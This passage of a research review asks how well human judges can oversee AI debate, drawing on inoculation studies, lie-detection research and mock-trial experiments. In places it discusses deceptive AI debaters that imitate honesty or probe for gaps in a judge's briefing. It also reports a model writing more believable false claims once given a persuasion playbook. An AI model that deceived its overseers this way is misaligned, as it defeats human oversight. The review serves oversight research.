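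All of these conditions could hold in a debate. A careful judge could hear an impressive lie and then learn from the critic that the liar is untrustworthy. A week later, the judge may remember the argument better than the reason to distrust it. The meta-analysis covered cues such as an unreliable source, so a rebuttal of the argument itself may last longer. A judge who has to wait should at least reread both sides before giving a verdict.

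## Prebunking and training people to spot manipulation

A rebuttal can also come before the false claim it answers. Psychologists call this prebunking, or inoculation, and an overseer could use it to prepare judges before a debate. Prebunking usually makes people trust misleading material less, but researchers disagree about whether it makes them better at telling true from false or less trusting of everything.

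### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Some vaccines contain a weakened virus, which prepares the body to fight the real one. As *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains, a psychological inoculation usually has two parts, a warning that someone may try to change your mind and a weak example of the argument with its refutation. The warning gives people a reason to defend their belief, and the refuted example shows them how.

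Prebunking can protect a belief even against arguments it didn't refute. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which refuting different arguments from those in the later attack protected the belief about as well as refuting the same ones.

The theory does not require the protected belief to be true. A liar who speaks first could tell the judge, "My opponent will show you a safety report. Companies write those reports to hide problems." If the truthful speaker then produces a sound safety report, the judge already has a reason to dismiss it.

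McGuire's early work protected particular beliefs, and some researchers still inoculate people against a single false claim. Others teach people to recognise a technique used in many false claims, such as scapegoating. An overseer can use only the second approach, because they don't know before the debate which answer is false. Inoculation can also be passive, where people are given the refutation, or active, where they have to work it out themselves, for example in a game.

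### A text, five videos and a game

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested an inoculation text about a single claim. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after reading a misleading petition that suggested scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among people who read only the petition, but rose from 85% to 92% among people who read the inoculation text first. The petition cannot have caused that rise, so the text probably taught people about the consensus as well as protecting them against the petition.

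*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of technique inoculation. The researchers made five 90-second videos, one each on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one. They then rated ten social media posts, some using the technique being tested and others covering similar content without it.

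The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique each one taught (d = 0.28 to 0.68) more than their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d = 0.10 to 0.32). The smallest effect, 0.10 for scapegoating, could have been due to chance.

Roozenbeek and his co-authors also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some of these viewers answered a question about which technique a headline used. They did better than similar users who had not seen a video, but the difference was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. If 50% of the untrained users answered correctly, an effect this size would mean that about 54% or 55% of the trained users did.

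In the game *Bad News*, a form of active inoculation, players spend about 15 minutes building a fake news business with six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. In Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, 1,216 players rated actual social media posts before and after the game. On a seven-point reliability scale, their average rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 for misinformation and from 5.35 to 5.18 for real news. The study had no control group, and the players had chosen to visit the game's website.

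### Separating discrimination from distrust

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones before training. The table gives three possible results of training. The last column is the chance that the judge finds a random true claim more believable than a random false one, assuming believability is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds.

| Result of training | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) | True claim rated above false one |
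|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 83% |
| Both fall by 10 points | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 | 83% |
| Only false claims fall, by 10 points | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 88% |
| False claims fall by 20 points, true ones by 10 | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 | 90% |

When belief falls by 10 points for both true and false claims, the judge has only become more suspicious. In the bottom row, the judge has become both more suspicious and more accurate, so greater distrust doesn't rule out getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

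The last column, the area under the curve (AUC), is the most relevant to a debate judge, who compares two answers. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Researchers can calculate it from ratings on a scale without deciding which rating counts as accepting a claim.

### The dispute over the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this analysis to five earlier papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. They concluded that the games made people rate all news as less true. When the true and false items were comparable, they found no improvement in people's ability to tell true from false.

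Their evidence that distrust grew is strong, but the evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker. In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Across all eight comparisons of ratings before and after a game, AUC rose by a simple average of 0.02, with seven increases and no decreases. Five of the eight changes were too small to distinguish from chance. In the five control groups, the average change was close to zero. The games may therefore have improved discrimination slightly while increasing distrust much more.

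The two camps also disagree about how much the distrust matters. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden argued that a small fall in trust in real news is not a great concern, because players still rated real headlines as reliable and people shouldn't rely completely on a single source. In reply to this kind of argument, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham said that, for example, someone who rejects good evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work may do more harm than someone who believes that 5G towers cause the disease.

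*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 42 studies, seemed to show that inoculation works. In these studies, inoculation lowered belief in false items (d = −0.36), raised belief in true ones (d = 0.20) and improved people's ability to tell the two apart (d = 0.20).

In August 2025, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, by Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, reported serious errors in the meta-analysis by Lu's team. The critics said that at least 11 of the 31 studies on belief in false items, and at least 11 of the 26 on belief in true items, should have been excluded. They also said that Lu's team had used implausible sample sizes for some studies and had classified videos as active inoculation whether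 or not viewers did any refuting. That same month, Lu, Hu and colleagues clarified their methods in *Correction* but gave no revised main estimates. The finding that inoculation raises belief in true items is therefore unreliable. The critics had fewer objections to the estimate for telling true items from false ones, which came from only 12 studies, though they thought at least two more belonged in it.

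Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues then did their own signal detection analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

This is the largest analysis of the question, but all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Tom Stafford pointed out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the experiments could share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, and that more experiments with the same flaw would not help. He also cited an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. However,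 *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists that study as evidence about fact-checks and media-literacy tips, so it may have little bearing on inoculation.

The experiments probably disagree partly because participants had to tell different things apart. The posts that Roozenbeek's team called manipulative were not always false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* defends this approach with a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate but implied, without evidence, that the vaccine had killed him. Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested whether people could tell true content from false. Training against emotional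 manipulation helped them do this only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

A debate judge has to find the true answer, and manipulation is only a clue to who is telling the truth. Suppose 60% of dishonest speeches and 30% of honest ones appeal to fear. A judge who starts at even odds and hears such an appeal should put the chance that the speaker is lying at about 67%. But if the liar knows about the judge's training and stops appealing to fear, the same clue will lead the judge to suspect honest speakers who still do.

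### Discrediting a source in advance

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning about the source of a message rather than about a manipulation technique. In the second of two experiments, 620 Americans read either a neutral text or an article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article's seven main arguments, using invented experts and statistics. Before the article, some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make up evidence. Others read a short debunking afterwards, which called some of the arguments misleading and described criticisms of the theory. Another group read both the warning and the debunking.

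The advance warning lowered trust in AI but did not reliably reduce people's agreement with the article's position (d = 0.25). The debunking reduced agreement (d = 0.36). Among people who received both, agreement was not distinguishable from that of people who had read only the neutral text. In the first experiment, with 603 people, the advance warning also lowered trust without reducing agreement, and ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed neither trust nor agreement.

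Debunking did not clearly beat the warning, because the difference between their effects (0.36 and 0.25) could easily be due to chance. The published statistics imply an effect of about 0.65 for the combination, close to the sum of the other two. That suggests the warning had a small effect that the experiment was too small to detect on its own. The experiment also measured opinions on economic policy, which is a less direct test than asking whether the invented evidence was real.

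Spearing and her co-authors suggest that participants distrusted the article but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. A debate judge is often in a similar position, so the critic still has to supply the specific refutation. Warning the judge beforehand may make the refutation somewhat more effective.

### The misinformation playbook

Guo and colleagues used an AI model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages, to find out which techniques are worth teaching. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabricated information. The team turned these patterns into a briefing, with a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false.

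In the human experiment, 749 Americans received the full briefing, part of it, a reminder to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. The full briefing widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, a secondary result that only just reached significance.

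The benefit was larger for claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, than for claims on familiar ones, where it widened by 0.04. Average belief in true claims was almost the same in every group, so the briefing did not cause general distrust. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected their answers. More people also dropped out of the groups that learned the strategies, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. The result for unfamiliar topics is encouraging for debate, because overseers would use debate on questions that judges know little about, but the evidence is limited.

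The tests with AI evaluators gave much larger effects. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to judge claims while playing various American adults. The full briefing widened the gap between its belief ratings for true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the full briefing. When Gemini was taught the strategies without the reminder, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points because only its ratings of true claims fell. An overseer who teaches an AI judge about manipulation should therefore include the reminder and test the judge on true claims too.

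The same knowledge can help a liar. When the team gave a model the playbook and asked it to write false claims, the average believability rating from unbriefed AI evaluators rose from 2.68 to 2.94. Fully briefed evaluators rated these claims at about 2.36. This part of the study used only false claims, so the drop could reflect general distrust as well as a better ability to tell true claims from false ones. This part also had no human evaluators.

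### How long training lasts and how far it transfers

Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month after they read a text, played a game or watched a video. The table shows the size of the protective effect (d) at each time point. Each format had its own outcome measure, so the decline within a row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Inoculation | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
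|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not reliable) | not reliable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | not given | 0.23 |

How well people remembered the lesson best predicted how long the protection lasted. A second video that repeated how to spot the technique raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44. With a second video that only repeated the warning, the effect was 0.26, hardly better than with no second video. Judges who work for months would therefore benefit more from practice than from reminders that someone may try to deceive them.

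Training works less well against techniques it did not cover. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden found that *Bad News* reduced trust by d = 0.37 for misinformation that used the techniques it taught, but reduced belief by only d = 0.10 for false headlines that did not use them. The smaller effect appeared with only one of the two sets of headlines. The two results also come from different questions, one about reliability and the other about accuracy, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of transfer.

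Poor transfer is a bigger problem in a debate than on social media, because training gives a deceptive debater a reason to look for techniques the judge's briefing left out. A fair test of a briefing would let both debaters practise against briefed judges, then measure how often those judges pick the true answer.

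## How well people detect lies

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people can tell when someone is lying. People who have only a stranger's words and manner to go on do barely better than chance. When a dishonest speaker's argument seems sound, judges therefore probably can't rely on the way the speaker talks or behaves to recognise the dishonesty.

### Accuracy close to chance

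*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) gives the best-known estimate, combining results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly. They tended to believe statements, so they correctly classified 61% of the true ones but only 47% of the lies. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told truths from lies, was 0.24, where zero means guessing.

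Accuracy varied little between experiments. The most successful group of judges averaged 73%, but fewer than one group in seven averaged more than 60%, and the extreme results came from experiments with few judgements. The meta-analysis also gives a standardised effect size of about d = 0.40, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. This is consistent with 54% accuracy because the effect size compares judges' advantage over guessing with the spread between judges, and that spread is small. For an overseer, the 54% is the more relevant figure.

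In the standard design, students record statements, usually half of them lies, and other students who don't know them mark each one as a truth or a lie. A typical judge sees 16 speakers, and the median statement lasts 52 seconds. The judge has to decide on the spot, cannot look anything up and, in most experiments, cannot ask questions. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges were trained, had special aids or already knew the speaker.

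About 40% of the groups judged speakers who had some special motivation to be convincing, and these groups were about as accurate as the others. This bears on critics' frequent objection that the lies in this research are trivial. Motivated speakers seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. *Why Don't People Lie More?* describes an experiment that paid students more if viewers believed their videos, and paid viewers more for judging correctly. The students recorded 200 videos in which they told the truth or lied about a news event, and the viewers did little better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, so they overestimated how well people could tell the two apart. These rewards were small compared with what a criminal suspect has to lose, but Bond and DePaulo report that studies of high-stakes lies also found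 accuracy within a few points of 50%.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In 20 comparisons, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors assessed the same statements as laypeople. The professionals did very slightly worse (d = −0.025), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the wider set of studies, professionals called 52% of statements true and laypeople 56%, so their work may make them a little more suspicious.

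Seeing the speaker doesn't help much. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. Those who read transcripts did better, and about as well as those who could hear the speaker. A judge who reads a written debate therefore loses very little by not seeing or hearing the debaters.

### Weak cues

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs of any kind. The first explanation seems plausible because popular beliefs about lying are often wrong. In a survey of 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly mentioned sign of lying in 51 of them. But *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists 32 studies of eye contact in which the average difference between liars and truth-tellers was d = 0.01, or almost none.

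*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the two explanations by looking at what judges respond to rather than what they say they respond to. Eye contact correlated only weakly with judges' decisions (−0.15). Judges were much more likely to suspect people who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and they also distrusted implausible stories with few details. These are mostly sensible cues. Across 25 sets of speakers, the behaviours that judges associated with lying were largely those that liars showed (a correlation of 0.72).

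Hartwig and Bond then split judges' accuracy, expressed as a correlation between actual lies and suspected lies, into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well observable behaviour predicts whether someone is lying, the 0.63 how well it predicts whether a judge will suspect them, and the 0.93 how closely those two sets of predictions agree. If judges relied on exactly the right cues, the last factor would be 1 and accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. For the things people judge in other fields, the first factor averages 0.80. If lies were as predictable from behaviour, accuracy would rise to 0.47.

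The 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers and assumed that unmeasured behaviour had no effect on accuracy. When they replaced that assumption with typical values from other fields, they got between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, weak cues would limit judges more than a poor choice of cues would.

Individual cues are weak signs of lying. Liars give fewer details than truth-tellers, but the average difference across 24 studies is d = 0.30. At that size, a randomly chosen true statement would be more detailed than a randomly chosen false one only about 58% of the time. Estimates for other cues have shrunk as evidence accumulated. Levine points out that the estimated effect of lying on vocal pitch fell from d = 2.26 in a 1981 review to 0.21 in a 2003 review, and the effect on pupil size fell from 1.49 to 0.39.

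This helps explain why training people to read behaviour has had little success. Hartwig and Bond cite an experiment in which judges became slightly more accurate whether they were taught real cues or useless ones, perhaps because they tried harder. Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars behave differently from truth-tellers would be more useful than teaching judges what to look for.

### The truth default and the share of lies

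In these experiments, researchers ask people to look for lies. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people otherwise accept what they hear without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

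Levine considers this trust useful, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Warning people about deception makes them catch more lies but reject more truths, and the two changes roughly cancel out when half of the statements are lies. With any other mixture, a judge's accuracy depends on how many lies there are. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this as a formula:

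accuracy = p × (share of truths believed) + (1 − p) × (share of lies disbelieved)

where p is the proportion of statements that are true.

Suppose a judge believes 74% of true statements and 66% of lies. If half of the statements are true, the judge calls 70% of them true and is right 54% of the time, the same as the average judge in the meta-analysis. The table shows how the same judge does on 1,000 statements from mostly honest speakers, an even mixture, and mostly liars.

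| Statements | Truths believed | Lies disbelieved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 true, 100 false | 666 | 34 | 70% |
| 500 true, 500 false | 370 | 170 | 54% |
| 100 true, 900 false | 74 | 306 | 38% |

The judge's ability to tell truth from lies is the same in every row. By believing everyone, the judge would do even better in the mostly honest group, with 90% accuracy, but would be right only 10% of the time in the mostly dishonest group.

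*The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments that support the formula. People judged speakers in live conversations, with 120, 205 and 243 participants in the respective experiments. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest statements (an average correlation of 0.61). This happened whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker.

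A general tendency to trust doesn't favour either side in a debate, because the judge has to pick one of them. In consultancy, however, it could make overall accuracy misleading, depending on how often the consultant lies. If the consultant argued for the false answer in only 10% of sessions, a judge who believed two thirds of the lies could still be right 70% of the time and might seem reliable. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy on true and false answers separately.

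### Knowledge, questions and evidence

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which Park, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie. They had often taken days, weeks or months to discover it, and had relied on physical evidence or information from other people. People also commonly learned of lies through confessions.

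People also judge better when they know something about the subject. If a colleague claims to have spent Monday in the library, someone who knows that it closes on Mondays can tell that the claim is false without studying the colleague's face. Levine argues that deliberate thinking helps when judges can compare a statement with known facts, assess the speaker's motives and check what the speaker says. When they can't check anything in a statement, he expects their accuracy to stay near chance however carefully they think.

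Questions can help too, but only if the answers reveal something. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a robust finding called the probing effect. People are more likely to believe someone they have seen answer questions, even if the questioning doesn't change what that person says, and their accuracy doesn't improve. In consultancy, a judge who asks vague questions may therefore become more confident in a liar without learning anything.

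The best-studied way of asking useful questions is the strategic use of evidence, in which an interviewer holds back what they know until the speaker has committed to a story. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 experiment on a mock theft. All the suspects had touched a briefcase, but only the guilty ones had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, both groups gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers could not tell them apart. When the interviewer first asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase, many liars denied going near it, which contradicted the fingerprint evidence.

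In the most striking test, reported in *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), police trainees who had learned the technique interviewed suspects themselves and judged them correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for other trainees. The experiment had 82 trainees, and these percentages match 35 correct judgements out of 41 and 23 out of 41. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but an experiment this small gives only a rough estimate of the benefit. The interviewers also had genuine evidence, which judges in the standard design don't have.

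Later research supports the effect on suspects' statements more clearly than it supports the size of the gain in accuracy. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually rather than at the start. However, smaller studies tended to find different effects from larger ones, a possible sign of publication bias, so the review advises considerable caution about the size of some effects. An experiment in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength* (2024) again found more contradictions with late disclosure. It found no clear effect of evidence strength, but its attempts to vary that strength did not consistently change how strong people thought the evidence was.

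Another approach is to make lying more difficult. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2008 experiment in which suspects told their story in reverse order. Liars showed more signs of deception, and observers judged these statements more accurately. This would probably work less well on an AI system, which can write a consistent story in any order without the strain a human liar feels.

### What a critic adds

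Suppose a judge hears one truthful and one lying speaker and picks whichever seems more honest. With a d′ of 0.24, the judge would pick the truthful speaker about 57% of the time. This assumes that AI debaters give away as much as the people in these experiments, and they probably give away less. Levine thinks people do better than chance largely because a small minority are very bad liars. If one liar in six were completely transparent and judges guessed about everyone else, average accuracy would be 54%. Training that rewards a debater for winning would tend to remove such obvious signs of lying.

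Judges trust people who seem competent and certain and who give plenty of detail. Relying on these signs is sensible with people, but it could favour a deceptive AI system, because a language model can easily invent detail. Training a debater against judges who reward these signs could increase that advantage by teaching it to imitate honesty.

A critic is much more useful when it finds a checkable contradiction. Suppose a critic can show that an opponent's claim conflicts with a verified document in 60% of cases where the opponent is lying and in 5% of cases where the opponent is truthful, perhaps because of an innocent slip. A judge who starts at even odds should put the chance of a lie at about 92% after seeing such a conflict, and at about 30% if a competent critic searches and finds none. An average judge's impression that a speaker is lying should raise the chance from 50% to only about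 55%.

Checking claims against evidence can also reveal sincere speakers' errors. Even a perfect lie detector would miss these errors, because the speakers believe what they are saying.

The large gains from holding back evidence may not carry over to debate. A guilty suspect contradicts the fingerprints because he doesn't know the interviewer has them. In a debate between two copies of a model that have read the same text, the liar knows what the critic could quote. This is more like the interviews in which the suspect heard about the fingerprints first and came up with an innocent explanation. The critic can still ask for specific commitments before choosing which evidence to use, as a lawyer may do in cross-examination. The liar in OpenAI's photograph game made such a commitment when he called the cat's eye a blade of grass. But this works only if the lie implies something that the evidence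 contradicts and the critic can find it. An experimenter could measure the value of surprise by giving the critic a few documents the opponent has not seen.

### False text written by AI

Research on AI-written disinformation gives some idea of how people judge false text without a human speaker. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged whether a text was true and whether a person or an AI system had written it. They correctly judged 65.8% of the legitimate AI-written texts to be true and 75.1% of the fake ones to be false. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1, much higher than in the usual lie-detection experiments, and show a slight tendency to disbelieve.

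This doesn't mean that AI systems are worse liars than people. Readers can compare a news-like text with what they already know, which people usually can't do when they watch a stranger describe a private experience. The fake texts may have been implausible, and the models that wrote them, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. The models also didn't have to defend their claims in conversation, as a deceptive debater would.

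Participants were much worse at recognising whether AI had written a text. They correctly identified 58.6% of the fake AI texts as AI-written but only 44.6% of the legitimate ones, which is below chance. Distrusting texts that sound artificial would therefore be a poor way to spot false ones.

Outside an experiment, readers may not even consider whether a text is false. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies truth-default theory to AI and begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, but a reader who searches for it can often discover the problem in a minute. Levine calls fact-checking the gold standard for this reason, but people need some prompt to do it. In a debate, the opponent can prompt the judge by pointing out which reference to look up.

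## Mock trials and opposing experts

In an American trial, the opposing lawyer's job is to point out what is wrong with a witness's evidence, either by questioning the witness in front of the jury or by calling another expert who disagrees. Jurors who may know nothing about the subject then have to choose between paid, practised speakers who want opposite verdicts. This is probably the existing institution closest to an AI debate. In mock trials, an opponent helps jurors when the flaw is easy to explain, but when it isn't, jurors often trust both sides less without getting better at telling good evidence from bad.

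### What a mock trial can measure

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage from any that got in. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has tested these safeguards for three decades and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

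In a typical experiment, students or members of the public read or watch a shortened trial and give a verdict. Because researchers usually cannot tell whether the verdict is right, they plant a flaw in an expert's study in some versions of the trial and leave the study sound in others. A safeguard makes jurors more sensitive to quality if it widens the gap between how much they rely on the sound study and how much they rely on the flawed one, rather than just lowering both.

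Mock trials are short, their verdicts have no real consequences, and the jurors often decide without discussing the case. A flawed study can still reach a true conclusion, so a juror who spots the flaw hasn't necessarily found the right answer.

### Opposing experts

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research. Their mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied the quality of that expert's research and the prosecution's response. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who criticised the defence expert's methods.

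When the prosecution called an expert, jurors became sceptical of all the expert testimony and gave more guilty verdicts. The effect was the same whether the defence expert's research was sound or unsound, and criticism of the methods made no difference. Levett ran three further studies for her dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, to find out why. According to Kovera's review, jurors took the disagreement as a sign that scientists in general did not accept the research, and came to doubt both experts.

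In ordinary science, it is reasonable to infer from experts' disagreement that a question is unsettled, because experts seldom dispute a well-established result. The inference makes no sense in a debate, where the rules require the speakers to disagree even when the answer is obvious to both. A judge who made it anyway would discount both speakers and fall back on a prior belief. An overseer should therefore warn judges that the presence of an opponent is not evidence about the answer.

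Opposing experts have done better in some experiments. Angela Jones and Kovera found in 2015 that an opposing expert made jurors more sensitive to the quality of a study when the expert used a visual demonstration to show how each flaw undermined the study's conclusion. In another mock trial, about a sexual assault, 155 participants heard invalid testimony comparing hair samples. A defence expert who explained the testimony's limits increased the number of not-guilty verdicts, while a judge's instructions had no effect. But the hair testimony was invalid in every version of that trial, so the result could reflect either general scepticism or better judgement.

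### Cross-examination

Cross-examination can help jurors recognise at least one kind of flaw in a study, a missing control group. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found this in a 2015 experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science article, in which the lawyer's questions were well informed. Suppose an expert reports that men who saw sexually suggestive material behaved badly towards women at work. A lawyer needs only a question or two to bring out that, without a comparison group of men who had not seen the material, the study can't show that it made any difference.

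Cross-examination failed in an earlier experiment in which the expert's study did not measure what it claimed to measure. It also failed in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013). Mock jurors watched a video of a civil trial in which an expert relied on an intelligence test. In some versions the test gave inconsistent scores, and in some the examiner's expectations could have biased the results. Questions that explained these problems did not help jurors judge the test's quality, whether a lawyer or a judge asked them.

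A missing control group may be easier to understand than other flaws in a study. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found that jurors with no help rated a study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when a second difference between the groups could explain the result or when the experimenter could have influenced it. The evidence is mixed, because in some of Kovera's own experiments unaided jurors failed to notice even that the control group was missing. Cross-examination may mainly help people recognize flaws they could almost have seen for themselves.

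A cross-examiner also has to find a flaw before exposing it. Austin gave 95 lawyers a summary of the intelligence test and asked what they would do. They rated the test lower when its scores were inconsistent, but they did not write questions that would have exposed the inconsistency. When the test's examiner could have biased the results, their ratings were no lower, although some wrote questions about this possible bias. In a 2002 study by Kovera and colleagues, lawyers questioned the design of a sound study as often as the design of flawed ones, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony. If lawyers object whether or not a study is flawed, their objections don't help jurors tell which studies are sound.

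An AI critic would probably find more flaws than these lawyers did, but it has the same reason to object to everything, so the judge has to evaluate the content of each objection. Thompson and Scurich (2019) reported in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science* that jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after lawyers cross-examined him about subjective judgement and possible bias. In a debate, such questions are useful only if they reduce the liar's credibility more than the truthful speaker's.

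### Advisers who know the answer and may lie

Researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems, which avoids the difficulty of scoring verdicts. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, gave 324 students problems, each with two possible answers, from the SAT (an American university entrance test). Students had 60 seconds per problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank.

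For each problem, the experimenter picked two students at random as advisers and showed them the right answer. One adviser earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. Everyone knew about these incentives, but the other students did not know which adviser gained from correct answers, and both advisers could lie.

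In the basic version, each adviser only named an answer. In others, advisers paid a fine for lying, or the experimenter checked their statements and replaced any false ones with the truth before the students saw them. In another version, the advisers argued. Each had three turns to write a reason or pick one from a list of correct and incorrect reasons, and the students then read a transcript.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, later separated easy problems from hard ones, which fewer than half of the students solved alone. The table gives their estimates of average earnings beside the earlier estimates of how much each arrangement raised the chance of a right answer, compared with no advice.

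| Arrangement | Gain in chance of a right answer | Earnings per easy problem | Earnings per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | – | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Advisers name an answer | 14 points | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Advisers exchange reasons, free of charge | 44 points | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| 50% chance of checking | 23 points | $0.50 | −$0.09 |
| 50% chance of checking, $1 fine if caught | 46 points | $0.35 | $0.43 |
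| Certain checking | 54 points | $0.45 | $0.38 |
| $1 fine for any lie | 51 points | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| $15 fine for any lie | 56 points | $0.53 | $0.40 |

(Nobody could earn more than 50 cents on a problem. The figure of 53 cents comes from the statistical model.)

Competition alone helped little, if at all. The 14-point gain was not quite distinguishable from zero, and average earnings did not reliably improve. Students did much better when both advisers told the truth. They seem to have assumed that two advisers with opposite interests would agree only on the truth. This was nearly always correct, because there were only two cases in which both advisers lied. A debate judge can't use this shortcut, because the debaters never agree.

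The exchange of reasons is much closer to a debate. The chance of a right answer rose by 44 points, even though the adviser on the students' side always told the truth and the other always lied. The advisers' roles were random, so the truthful ones should have been no more skilled than the liars on average. This is some of the better human evidence for a truth advantage, but it doesn't show how much the opponent contributed, because no version had a single adviser giving reasons, as in consultancy.

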